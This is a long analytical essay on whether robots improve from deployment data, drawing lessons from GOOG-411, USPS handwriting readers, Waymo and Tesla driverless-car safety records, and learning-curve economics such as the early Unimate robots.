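Companies often publish the number of hours their robots have recorded, but this number is a poor guide to how much the robots have learned. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Ambi pre-trained PRIME-1 on 20 million images from 150,000 hours of parcel sorting. Those images made up about 1% of the data Ambi had collected, though the rest may still prove useful.

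Some people in the industry make the same complaint. Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026) reports from a Chinese AI conference in July that many companies' data loops exist mainly as a concept, because they have not built the systems that feed data back into training. Dong Le, of the Beijing Institute of General Artificial Intelligence, said that no amount of data is meaningful if a model only relearns scenes it has already seen. One company tried training on more than 200,000 examples from over 20 brands of robot, but could not use them until it had converted them to a single format.

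Months in service can be a misleading measure in the same way. Google's 23 robots collected 32,500 attempts at sorting waste during 14 months in offices. In practice rooms, 20 robots collected 540,000 in four months, about 67 times as many per robot per month, because the rooms never ran out of rubbish. The researchers regularly recreated the most common office scenes in the practice rooms. The deployment was useful partly because the researchers learned from it what the robots should practise, which a count of hours would not measure.

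A rising success rate may also come from an easier job. The developer may have improved the lighting, dropped a difficult product or turned away customers with awkward sites. These can be sensible business decisions, but the resulting gains are not evidence that the robot has learned.

Gains from a new base model are the easiest to mistake for gains from deployment data. Weave's robots worked without help for much more of the time after switching from π0.5 to π0.6, and Ultra's success rate rose too. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a later model enabled a new robot to fold laundry, although the company had no laundry-folding data for that robot. A laundromat's robots would improve sharply after such an update, even if the data they had collected there contributed nothing.

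Comparing a model with its competitors also doesn't show whether deployment data improved the model. *Cortex 2.0* (2026) describes a model for industrial robots that continuously learns from live operations, and compares it with open-source policies. If the model performs better, the reason could be its design, its pre-training or its deployment data. Measuring how much the deployment data contributed would require comparing the model with a version of it trained without them.

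## Earlier technologies that had to be used before the data existed

Some earlier machines also needed users before they worked well. Speech recognition needed recordings of thousands of people talking to a computer, but few people bother to talk to a computer that can't understand them. Mail-sorting machines had to deal with handwriting years before any software could read it reliably. Google and the US Postal Service (USPS) both deployed unfinished systems, but only Google clearly used the resulting data to improve its system.

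### Google's free telephone directory

For years, researchers knew in theory how to build a speech recogniser but, according to Slate, did not know how to get enough recorded speech or computing power.

A speech recogniser needs an acoustic model, which represents the sounds of words, and a language model, which predicts which words are likely to follow one another. Google (2011) explained that it could build the language model from typed searches. The acoustic model was harder, because one way to train it was to collect more than 100 hours of spoken searches and have people transcribe them, and few people would speak a search until some service could recognise it.

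GOOG-411 was Google's free phone line for finding businesses in the United States. A caller named a city, then a business or a type of business. Software turned the words into a Google Maps search and read out one to eight results. The caller could then ask to be connected to a business or to receive its details by text message. Google's traffic records begin in September 2006, and *Google Tests Directory Assistance for Phones* (2007) reported in April that the company was inviting all US callers to try the service.

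Google kept the call recordings from the start, but its executives gave different reasons for building its free directory assistance service. Google Operating System (2007), an unofficial blog, quotes the Google executive Marissa Mayer as doubting that the service would make money. She said the real reason for it was that "we need to build a great speech-to-text model". Mike Cohen, who built Google's speech group, said in Xconomy's *Inside Google’s Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) that the main aim was to offer Google's local search by phone, though the recordings were also valuable training data.

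Unlike most robot companies, Google chose not to have people take over when the GOOG-411 software failed. In *Deploying GOOG-411*, Bacchiani, Beaufays and colleagues explain that operators would change how callers used the system, and that the team expected the software to keep improving without operators. For example, a caller who expects a person to come on the line might give up on the machine after one try, and Google would then have no recording of a second try.

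Callers put up with the mistakes because the service was free and they could try again or hang up if they heard the wrong business. Bacchiani and colleagues presumed that their system was about as accurate as commercial ones, which understood 50% to 80% of requests. At an 80% success rate, a parcel robot like the one in the earlier examples would lose money if each failure cost more than 28 cents.

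Google saved the calls, had people transcribe them, and retrained the main parts of the system on the transcripts. It always tested the system on the newest calls and added older ones to the training data. Callers also checked the results unintentionally, because someone who asked to be connected had probably heard the right business.

Over seven months, the share of business requests the system recognised correctly rose by about 25 percentage points, with the rate of wrongly accepted answers held at 10%. Over a year, the share of calls that ended with a connection or a text message rose by 35 points.

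Not all of this improvement came from the data. Google measured recognition on a different set of calls each time, and it was also fixing bugs and changing the menus. For example, more callers asked for a connection when the system offered them fewer results, although it understood them no better. The connection rate dropped sharply when the service officially launched, because many new callers were only trying it out.

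Bacchiani and colleagues also isolated the effect of data by training models on different amounts of speech and testing them on the same calls. Training the acoustic model on 64 times as much speech raised correct recognition by only 8 points. The same increase for the language model raised it by 18 points, or about 3 points for each doubling.

Google did not publish the absolute success rates. If its best models recognised 70% of requests, the failure rate fell with a slope of about 0.06 for the acoustic model and 0.11 for the language model. Both slopes are much shallower than the average of 0.276 that Sartor and Thompson found for robots. At a slope of 0.11, halving the failures takes several hundred times as much data. Google could get that much only from a service with far more users.

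### What the calls were worth

The researchers also compared three sources of data for the language model. Lists of official business names did worst, because people ask for "starbucks", not "starbucks coffee". Typed searches from Google Maps did best, with a recognition rate 33 points higher than the lists. Transcribed calls came within 6 points of typed searches, although Beaufays (2008), in *Deploying Goog411*, says Google had orders of magnitude fewer calls than searches. Combining all three sources was 5 points better than using typed searches alone.

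A spoken request was therefore far more useful than a typed one. People often typed "real estate" into Google Maps but rarely asked for it by phone, so the software could learn what callers wanted only from the calls. At the rate the model was improving, four times as many calls would have been as useful as the typed searches. A robot company that pre-trains on video of people and fine-tunes on a few hours of its own robots' recordings is in a similar position.

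In November 2008, Google launched Voice Search, which let iPhone users speak any web search. Its first models were built from GOOG-411 data and, according to Cohen, "performed very well". Google then improved them with recordings from Voice Search. MIT Technology Review (2008) pointed out that the data Google had used to build the system was tiny compared with what it could now collect.

The GOOG-411 calls helped with a new task, Voice Search, because both involved the same sounds. Cohen said that the names of cities and companies covered a great variety of sounds, and a recogniser that has learned those sounds can use them in any search. But most callers were American, and Google acknowledged that Voice Search worked best with American accents. British users were like a robot's second customer, whose site differs from the one where the robot learned.

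Google closed GOOG-411 in November 2010, after its newer voice products had largely replaced it. Voice Search had come a little over two years after the first recorded traffic.

### Reading handwritten addresses

A machine can sort a letter cheaply if the envelope carries a barcode for the delivery address. In 1988 USPS planned to have barcodes on virtually all letters by 1995. Its sorting machines could read many typed addresses and print the barcodes, but could hardly read handwriting.

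*Remote Computer Reading* (1991), an internal USPS request for funds, describes a system USPS was building so that it would not have to wait for software that could read every address. When a sorting machine could not read an address, it took a picture, printed an identification code on the back of the letter and set the letter aside. A clerk at a distant centre typed in the address from the picture. A second machine then read the code, looked up the clerk's answer and printed the barcode.

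From the start, USPS expected software to take over part of the typing. A planned "remote computer reader" would try to read the address in each picture before a clerk saw it. Because the letter was already waiting, this computer could spend much longer on an address than the sorting machine, which had to keep the mail moving. USPS approved the first 25 sites in 1990 without the computer readers, which were not finished. By April 1993 all 25 sites were running, and clerks read everything that the sorting machines could not.

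The system was worth using even when a person read every difficult address. WhatTheyThink's *Improved Recognition Technology To Save USPS $92.5 Million Annually* puts the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine. In a funding request from 2000, USPS assumed that a clerk cost $18.73 an hour and handled 614 pictures an hour, so typing 1,000 addresses cost about $31 in wages. Adding machine sorting brings the total to about $36, about a third less than sorting by hand, though this leaves out buildings, equipment and communication lines.

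The savings depended heavily on the clerks' wages, as they do for a robot with remote operators. In 1992 USPS expected a national network to save almost $700 million a year if private contractors did the typing. If its own employees did it at normal pay, the typing would cost twice as much and the investment would not be worthwhile. The postal workers' union challenged the use of contractors, and the dispute went to arbitration. In November 1993 the two sides agreed that USPS employees would do the work, with temporary staff working 70% of the hours, at an average of about $20 an hour instead of $29. By then the programme was about two years late, partly because of the dispute.

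### How the machines took over from the clerks

In 1992 and 1993, USPS tested computer readers from nine contractors on 500,000 pictures of mail that sorting machines had been unable to read, two-thirds of them handwritten. The better readers worked out the full delivery address for about 14% of the pictures and part of the address for another 46%. Clerks did not have to type any part the computer had already read, such as the five-digit ZIP code. The readers would cut the typing by about a quarter.

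USPS expected 29 readers, 25 of them for the first working sites, to cost $9.4 million and save $42.7 million a year. They would therefore pay for themselves in less than three months of full operation, even though they could fully read only one picture in seven. The clerks also caught most of their mistakes, so errors were less serious than if the readers had worked alone.

At first nearly all the benefit came from typed addresses. The readers' success with handwriting improved later:

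| Date | Handwritten addresses read by machine | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2% | First computer readers |
| Late 1997 | 23% to 25% | Handwriting software developed with the University at Buffalo |
| 1998 | 52% | Software from a second specialist, Parascript |
| June 1999 | 57% | Faster computers and further software |
| 2001 | 75% | Further software |
| 2004 | Over 80% | Further software |
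| A few years later | 89% | Further software |

The 1995, 1998 and last two figures come from *Becoming More Clear*, an article by Tanton, an executive at Lockheed Martin, which supplied the readers. USPS documents give 25% for late 1997 and 57% for 1999, and USPS's *2001 Comprehensive Statement on Postal Operations* (2001) gives 75%. Merry Mayer (1999), in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*, quotes a USPS manager who put the 1999 figure at 53%, possibly because the manager was counting a different set of letters. Either way, USPS had used clerks for about five years before software could read even a quarter of handwritten addresses, and for about nine before it could read three-quarters.

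USPS paid its contractor partly by results. In 1998 it expected each additional percentage point of handwriting read by machine to save about $3.6 million a year in typing costs, and it offered up to $4 million for each point. If the first tests showed a gain of less than 8.3 points, USPS would owe no more than $15 million. USPS could measure the gain because it ran each new version on a large sample of real envelopes.

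### Whether the clerks trained the machines

The clerks typed billions of addresses, each matched to a picture of the handwriting, and these pairs look like an ideal training set. The centres would have been an early deployment loop if the software had been trained on the clerks' answers, but neither the USPS documents nor the contractor's account mentions anyone doing this.

The documents instead attribute the gains mainly to research at Buffalo, specialist software companies and faster computers. When USPS asked for money in 2000 to test new software, it included funds for collecting pictures and "truthing", which presumably meant establishing the correct answer for each picture. This suggests that the clerks' ordinary work was not reliable or complete enough to use as a test. It was certainly incomplete, because clerks typed only the parts that the computer had missed.

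Deployment did help in a smaller way. The 1992 and 1993 tests included images that working machines in Tampa and South Jersey had failed to read, so contractors faced real failures rather than a sample of neat handwriting. The mail system is good evidence that human backup can make an unfinished machine economical to deploy, but it doesn't show that the backup will improve the machine. To get that improvement, a robot company has to deliberately record corrections in a form it can train on.

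### The last few per cent

USPS designed the centres as a temporary measure. In 1998 it had 54, with more than 25,000 employees and costs of almost $600 million a year. USPS closed most of them as the software improved. Its *Postal Operations* (2005) reports that 15 remained by then, and only the one in Salt Lake City has been open since 2014.

That centre is still open. USPS (2024) reports that machines can now read about 99% of addresses, including typed ones, compared with fewer than half in the 1990s. But more than 730 people worked at the Salt Lake City centre around the clock, handling about 2.3 million pictures a day. NALC's *The Remote Encoding Center* (2022), from the letter carriers' union, says clerks have to process a poorly written address every 4.1 seconds. One envelope gave only a ZIP code and a description of a yellow house near a gas station and a drugstore. The clerk sent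 it to the local post office, hoping somebody there would know the house.

The difficult cases also make up a much larger share of the cost than of the volume. In 2001 USPS sorted about 8% of its letters by hand, and those letters accounted for half of its sorting labour costs. A robot company with a 92% success rate could see a similar split if a person takes ten times as long to handle a failure as the robot takes to complete a task. Its investors should probably not assume that human backup will disappear after a few years.

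### Why robots are a harder case

| | GOOG-411 | Handwriting readers | Learning robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a failure | A few seconds of the caller's time | About 3 cents for a clerk to read the address, or a misdirected letter if the computer misreads it | $1 or more for a dropped parcel, and much more for damaged goods |
| Cost of more use | A little computing and a phone line | Almost nothing, up to the machine's capacity | Another robot once the first is busy |
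| Variety | Spoken requests for places and businesses | Addresses in one country | Different objects, movements and settings in each job |

In 1994 a computer reader cost about $309,000, and the first 25 sites sent theirs 5.6 billion pictures a year, or 224 million per machine. Spread over five years, the purchase price comes to about 0.03 cents a picture, compared with 4 cents an attempt for the parcel robot in the earlier examples. It would take about 120 such robots, each working 6,000 hours a year, to match one reader's yearly volume.

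Speech also yields many more examples per hour than robot demonstrations. If a spoken request lasts three seconds, an hour of recordings contains 1,200 of them, whereas an hour of robot demonstrations lasting a minute and a half each contains 40. Speech is easier to correct afterwards, too. A transcriber can listen to a call a week later and write down exactly what the system should have heard, but it is harder to write down the movement that would have stopped a robot from dropping a cup.

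Variety mattered less in the older cases because developers could define a correct answer in advance, whereas there is no list of every correct way to fold a shirt. The computer reader checked each address against a national directory, much as the library robot checked book titles against a catalogue. An untidy "Main Street" is easier to read if the directory has only one street in that ZIP code beginning with M.

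Developers can also reuse recordings of speech and images of handwriting to test each new version of their software, which takes only computing time. Google could run seven versions of its acoustic model on the same 20,000 requests, and USPS planned to compare contractors' software on the same 100,000 pictures. But a robot that grips a cup differently changes what happens next, so its developer usually has to run the whole attempt again.

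Developers can get some of this advantage by testing the robot's recognition separately from its movement, as Ambi did when it tested PRIME-1 on stored pictures.

### Letting the work wait

Robot companies could copy more directly how the mail system handled addresses its sorting machine could not read. The machine set the letter aside and kept sorting, and the clerk supplied the address some minutes later. In most of the robot deployments described earlier, the robot stops and waits for its operator.

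Suppose the parcel robot sets a difficult parcel aside and moves on to the next one. An operator spends 30 seconds studying a picture and marking where to grip, and the robot tries again later. The developer breaks even if the share of parcels that need help, $q$, satisfies

$$q \;\le\; \frac{v - Kt}{Kt + d\,w/U}$$

The symbols are the same as before, and the extra $Kt$ in the denominator is the cost of the second attempt. Because requests can queue, operators might be busy 90% of the time instead of 50%. If every second attempt succeeds, the robot can need help with about 25% of its parcels and still break even, compared with 13.3% when it waits. A small company would benefit most because it has too few robots to keep an operator busy with live requests.

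This works only if the operator's help is information, such as an address or a place to grip, and if the job can wait. A parcel can sit in a bin for ten minutes, but a half-folded shirt takes up the table, and a slipping glass needs help immediately. The recordings would also teach the robot less than a full correction, because they show where to grip but not how to move.

The two older systems could serve the public while they still performed poorly because their worst ordinary failures were a wrong phone number and a late letter. The failures of a robot that sorts parcels behind a fence are usually minor too. But a robot that carries hot pans around a family kitchen could burn someone, and a driverless car can kill somebody the first time it encounters a situation it has not learned to handle.

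## What driverless cars show about learning in use

Driverless cars are the closest thing to a learning robot that has completed the deployment loop. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel, 17 years after the project began at Google. Tesla collected far more driving data than Waymo, and did so more cheaply, but it removed the driver years later than Waymo did. Both companies also faced a second data problem, because showing that a car is safe can take more miles than teaching it to drive.

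### Two ways to collect miles

Tesla sold its cars before they could drive themselves. It launched the Roadster in 2008, fitted the first Autopilot hardware in 2014, and in the 2020s released Full Self-Driving, which drives while the owner supervises. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* reports that Tesla's fleet has more than 7.2 million cars, and that owners had covered 6.9 billion miles with Full Self-Driving by December 2025. The owners bought the cars and supervised them without pay. When an owner takes back the wheel, Tesla can learn from the correction, as a robot company learns from an intervention.

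Google had to pay for its cars' test driving. From 2009 to 2015 the cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles, with trained drivers ready to take over, and by the end Google had 55 cars. They carried cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and relied on detailed maps that Google had made in advance. Engineers also tested the software in simulation.

The project became Waymo in 2016 and expanded one area at a time. In 2018, Automotive Fleet reported that Waymo's driverless test cars in California could use only parts of five neighbouring towns. Today a Waymo car can contact a remote worker for advice in a confusing situation.

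| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | More than 7.2 million sold | About 4,500 |
| Miles | 6.9 billion with an owner supervising, to December 2025 | 271 million with no driver, to June 2026 |
| Sensors | Mainly cameras | Cameras, lidar and radar |
| Where the cars drive themselves | Almost anywhere an owner goes | Mapped areas of selected cities |
| First public rides with nobody in the driving seat | June 2025, Austin | October 2020, Phoenix suburbs |

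Google let a blind man ride alone through Austin in 2015, while Tesla's first passengers in 2025 rode with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat.

At an average of 25 miles an hour, Tesla's 6.9 billion miles come to about 31,000 years of driving, nearly a third of Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap. Waymo's driverless miles come to about 1,200 years, and it drove nearly all of them after opening to the public. When Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles without a driver in February 2023, it was using data from tens of millions of miles in all.

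### Volume and quality

A large fleet's main advantage is that it meets rare situations often. Google's early cars would have met a situation that occurs once in every million miles about once in six years. Waymo's fleet, which now drives about 50 million miles a quarter, would meet it about four times a week. Tesla's owners would have met it about 6,900 times.

But nobody can label 31,000 years of video, so Tesla has to pick out the useful moments. Most supervised miles are uneventful, and a careful owner may take over before the software makes a mistake. Paxton's argument that robots learn little from routine work also applies to motorway commuting.

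Waymo needed less data partly because its cars had less to learn. Lidar measures the distance to a parked lorry, while a camera-only system has to infer that distance from pictures. The car also has the positions of lanes and traffic lights from a map before it arrives.

The comparison can't show how much each of these differences contributed. Waymo also set itself a smaller job, since its cars work only in chosen cities, while Tesla's owners expect the software to work wherever they go. Tesla released unfinished software to customers and made them responsible for supervising it, whereas Waymo didn't open service in an area until it judged its cars safe there without a driver. With Waymo's sensors, maps and small territory, Tesla might have removed the driver years earlier.

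The safest conclusion is that a developer can start with much less data if it narrows the job and equips the machine well, and that a huge amount of data doesn't guarantee an early start. The narrow, well-equipped approach may not be cheaper across a whole country, though, because a car without lidar or detailed maps costs less to build and to move to a new city.

### Whether Waymo's cars improved

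Waymo's crash counts are rare evidence of whether a fleet improved after launch. When its cars had driven 71.1 million miles without a driver, they had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, or 0.48 per million miles. By June 2026, according to Waymo, the totals were 271.3 million miles and about 80 crashes. The cars thus had about 46 crashes over the later 200 million miles, or 0.23 per million, which is about half the earlier rate and too large a drop to be chance.

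Easier streets don't seem to explain the fall in Waymo's rate. The rate for human drivers in the same areas hardly changed, at 1.65 per million miles in Waymo's earlier comparison and 1.61 in the later one. Waymo's cumulative rate, plotted against total miles, fell with a slope of about 0.36, within the range of 0.3 to 0.6 that NIST gives for conventional machines in a reliability programme.

This doesn't show that data from passengers' rides caused the improvement. Waymo's engineers also changed the software and hardware over the same period, and they could have learned much of what they needed from simulation. Waymo could test this by comparing versions trained with and without the newer data, as Weave and Ultra did with their robots, but it has published no such comparison.

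### How many miles prove that a car is safe

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were at least as safe as people. Let $R$ be the probability that a car drives one mile without a failure. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without one is $R^n$. To be confident at level $C$ that the car is at least as reliable as $R$, the tester needs $R^n$ to be no more than $1 - C$, which gives

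$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so $R$ is $1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. At 95% confidence,

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

This is the same rule of thumb that gave 3,000 successes in a row for a 99.9% reliable robot. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years.

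The figure is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also worked out the distance for stricter tests and for commoner kinds of failure:

| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
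| The true rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release and would also need other methods, such as simulation and limited pilot schemes.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the distance in the first cell of the table, but this doesn't prove that its cars cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. RAND's rate also covers freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, which exclude freeways.

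The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's cars were in about 183 crashes that injured somebody, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,024 expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They were in about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured somebody, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so. Waymo counted every crash in which its car hit something or was hit while in traffic, whoever was at fault.

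Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data. Its most debatable step is raising the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates drivers never report. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. The comparison is with all human drivers, including drunk ones, so it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. The data also comes from cities that don't get much snow.

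Learning in use makes safety harder to prove. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a discussion among safety engineers, points out that RAND's calculation assumes that the system and the way people use it stay the same. A deployment loop is meant to change the system. If Waymo replaced its software every quarter, each version would drive about 50 million miles, which is more than enough to test for injuries but less than a fifth of the minimum needed to test for deaths. Adding up the miles of all versions, as Waymo does, is reasonable only if new versions are rarely worse than old ones.

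Waymo tests each new release against safety criteria before launch. In one study, it also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such tests depend on how realistically the simulated road users behave, but they let Waymo evaluate its software without waiting for fatal crashes.

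Regulators require far fewer miles than RAND calculated would be needed. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a maker of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying to deploy. Human drivers would on average cause about 0.04 reported injuries in 50,000 miles, so this much testing can reveal a bad system but can't show that a good one is safer than human drivers.

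### The case for releasing cars early

Kalra and David Groves argued in 2017 that if only use can prove that a car is safe, and use also makes it safer, then waiting can lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their scenarios. In the first, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

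In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, releasing driverless cars early saved more lives in the long run. This result depends on their assumptions about how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. According to RAND, the model takes both as inputs and does not predict them. Waiting could save about as many lives if the cars improved just as fast without wide use, but their full report, *The Enemy of Good*, calls this implausible.

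Waymo's experience makes it more plausible. At 71.1 million miles its cars already had 71% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers, and the reduction reached 82% with a few thousand cars in a handful of cities. Safety drivers, simulation and careful expansion seem to have produced much of the improvement that RAND expected from mass use. But Waymo's record covers only city streets, and Waymo achieved it partly through use. Waymo cites the RAND study as a reason not to wait for perfect cars, although its own cars were much more than "slightly safer" than human drivers early on.

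The main practical objection to early release is the risk to public trust. Kalra thought the right moment for release was probably somewhere between when the cars are slightly safer than human drivers and when they are nearly perfect, and she warned that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt". Cruise, a rival of Waymo owned by General Motors, shows how a crash can lead to such a backlash. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and dragged her. The California State Assembly notes that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

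The other objection concerns who bears the risk. Suppose human drivers would kill 1,000 people over some distance and driverless cars would kill 900. The cars save 100 lives overall, but they make different mistakes from people, so many of the 900 might have lived if humans had been driving. The pedestrians killed never agreed to take part, and most of the benefit from the cars' experience goes to people travelling decades later. The objection weakens as the cars get safer. At Waymo's rate of serious crashes, few people could be worse off, but a company that releases a barely safer car has much more to justify.

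RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was the president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said that this did not influence the study.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's trouble on freeways shows that using a robot can reveal a rare failure without quickly fixing it. Construction often closes freeway lanes, but a car drives many miles between closures, and the layout of cones and trucks differs each time.

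In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides after its cars drove into construction zones. When Waymo recalled the fleet in June to change the software, ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reported at least 13 such incidents. At the end of July, Barmann's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that the cars were about to return to freeways after six weeks of work.

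Despite the fix, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Brian Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Motor1, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five of Waymo's 13 operating areas as having offered them.

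Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, and as of 30 November they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One covers police officers' hand signals, and Waymo had finished that update on 6 November. The other covers closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that Waymo was still working on a remedy for that one, and reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. The department has given no date for lifting the ban, and first wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

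Thirteen incidents are enough to reveal a fault but may be too few for a system to learn every way that a road crew can close a lane. Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after the update.

The ban also interrupts the learning loop where Waymo most needs it, because its driverless cars can no longer gather experience on freeways. Waymo is now testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it is again paying people to collect miles, as Google did in 2009. Its excellent record on city streets did not prevent the ban, because a regulator judges the particular situation, not the average over 271 million miles.

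### What carries over to arms and humanoids

Robot developers can copy Waymo's order of work more easily than Tesla's. Waymo chose a small territory, kept a person ready to take over, removed that person once the evidence supported doing so, and then added territory. A robot company can do the same, starting in one depot, then adding others, and then handling a different kind of parcel. The freeway ban suggests treating each extension as a new job with its own tests, even if the robot has an excellent record on the old one.

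Robot developers mostly can't follow Tesla's route, since a robot is worth little to an owner who has to steer it. Tesla's cars also all do the same job with much the same controls, so one car's experience helps the rest, whereas robots have different hands and do different work. *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* points out that driving takes place on a flat plane, while handling objects involves constant contact.

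How much evidence is needed to trust a robot depends on the worst harm it could do. A robot arm behind a fence mostly risks damaging objects, so a buyer can judge it from a few thousand attempts. Humanoids in homes are closer to cars because they could seriously injure people. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that a home robot seriously injures someone no more than once in a million working hours, the robots would have to work three million hours without a serious injury. With one robot per home working two hours a day, that would take about 4,100 homes a full year. A major software update would weaken the evidence already collected.

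It would also be hard to say what accident rate is good enough for a home robot. Police record crashes and governments estimate how far people drive, so Waymo had a human benchmark. Nobody keeps comparable records of how many times people scald a child or drop a knife per hour of housework. Home robot companies may need to collect that data themselves before they can claim their robots are safer than people.

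Some robots can stop safely in situations where a car cannot. An arm that freezes over a conveyor delays work by a few seconds, whereas a car that freezes on a freeway is a danger. A humanoid is somewhere between the two, since one that loses power while standing may fall on somebody.

Google took 11 years to go from its first test cars to a public driverless service, and Tesla took 11 from its first Autopilot hardware to its first rides in Austin. Partly because of this history, *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)* predicted in late 2025 that fully autonomous home robots were five to ten years away. Robots may learn faster than cars did, since they can start from pre-trained models that did not exist in 2009. Better learning methods would do less to shorten the time needed to accumulate three million hours of safe work, which depends on how many robots are in people's homes.

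## Who pays for the early losses

A robot below its break-even reliability loses money every hour it works, and somebody has to cover the loss until it improves. Suppose the parcel sorter from the earlier examples succeeds 85% of the time and its developer pays the customer $1 for each dropped parcel. The robot earns $30.60 an hour, but the developer pays $45 in compensation and $12 in running costs, so the developer loses about $26 an hour.

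Teleoperated recording costs about $126 an hour, so even at that loss, deployment is the cheaper source of data if an hour of it teaches the robot at least a fifth as much. Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* quotes the roboticist Karl Pertsch, who expects robot data to become much cheaper once robots earn money while collecting it. But the developer recovers its losses only if the data makes the robot profitable and rivals do not catch up too soon.

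### Selling below cost to learn

Economists first studied this problem in ordinary manufacturing. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow built a theory of growth on the same idea, which he called learning by doing. If $c_1$ is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the $n$th is

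$$c_n = c_1\,n^{-b}$$

This is the same power law as the robot's learning curve, with cost in place of the failure rate. A 20% fall per doubling corresponds to a $b$ of 0.32.

Michael Spence worked out in 1981 how a learning curve affects prices. Each robot a firm builds makes its later robots cheaper to build. Ignoring interest, building one more today therefore raises the firm's total costs only by the cost of one extra robot at the end of production, when robots are cheapest to build. A firm that expects to build many robots can sensibly sell the early ones for less than they cost.

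Suppose the first robot costs $65,000 to build, each doubling of the total number built cuts the cost per robot by 20%, and the firm charges $25,000 for each. It loses $40,000 on the first robot, and the 20th is the first that costs less than $25,000 to build. By then the firm has lost about $180,000, which it recovers by about the 60th robot. If it builds 1,000, the last one costs about $7,000.

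The plan depends heavily on the slope. If each doubling cut the cost by only 10%, the firm would have to build about 540 robots before one cost less than its price, and would have lost about $2.4 million by then. A developer that sells unreliable robots to collect data takes the same kind of risk, usually without knowing its slope.

### The first Unimates

The starting figures in that example resemble those for the Unimate, the first industrial robot, which Unimation installed at a General Motors die-casting plant in New Jersey in 1961. *Industrial Robot History*, a robot dealer's web page, gives a manufacturing cost of $65,000 and a price of $18,000. Assembly Magazine and Smithsonian Magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans* both give $25,000, apparently for the price. With a manufacturing cost of $65,000, the loss would be $47,000 or $40,000, and another common figure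 is $35,000.

The exact loss on the first Unimate is uncertain, but a sale below cost fits what insiders remember. Munson (2010), who worked on the robot and later became a vice-president of Unimation, doesn't give its price but recalls that the company's cash flow was "entirely negative" when it started looking for partners abroad.

Unimates repeated programmed motions, so Unimation's engineers did the learning, not the robots. Unimation still took years to make a profit. General Motors later installed 66 more Unimates, which would have recovered the losses in the worked example, but that example leaves out the cost of designing the robot and finding customers. History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot*, quoting Wikipedia, dates Unimation's first profit to 1975. *The Curious History of Robots* (2024), from the manufacturing trade association AMT,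 says profit took 19 years, which agrees if the count starts in 1956, when some accounts say the company began.

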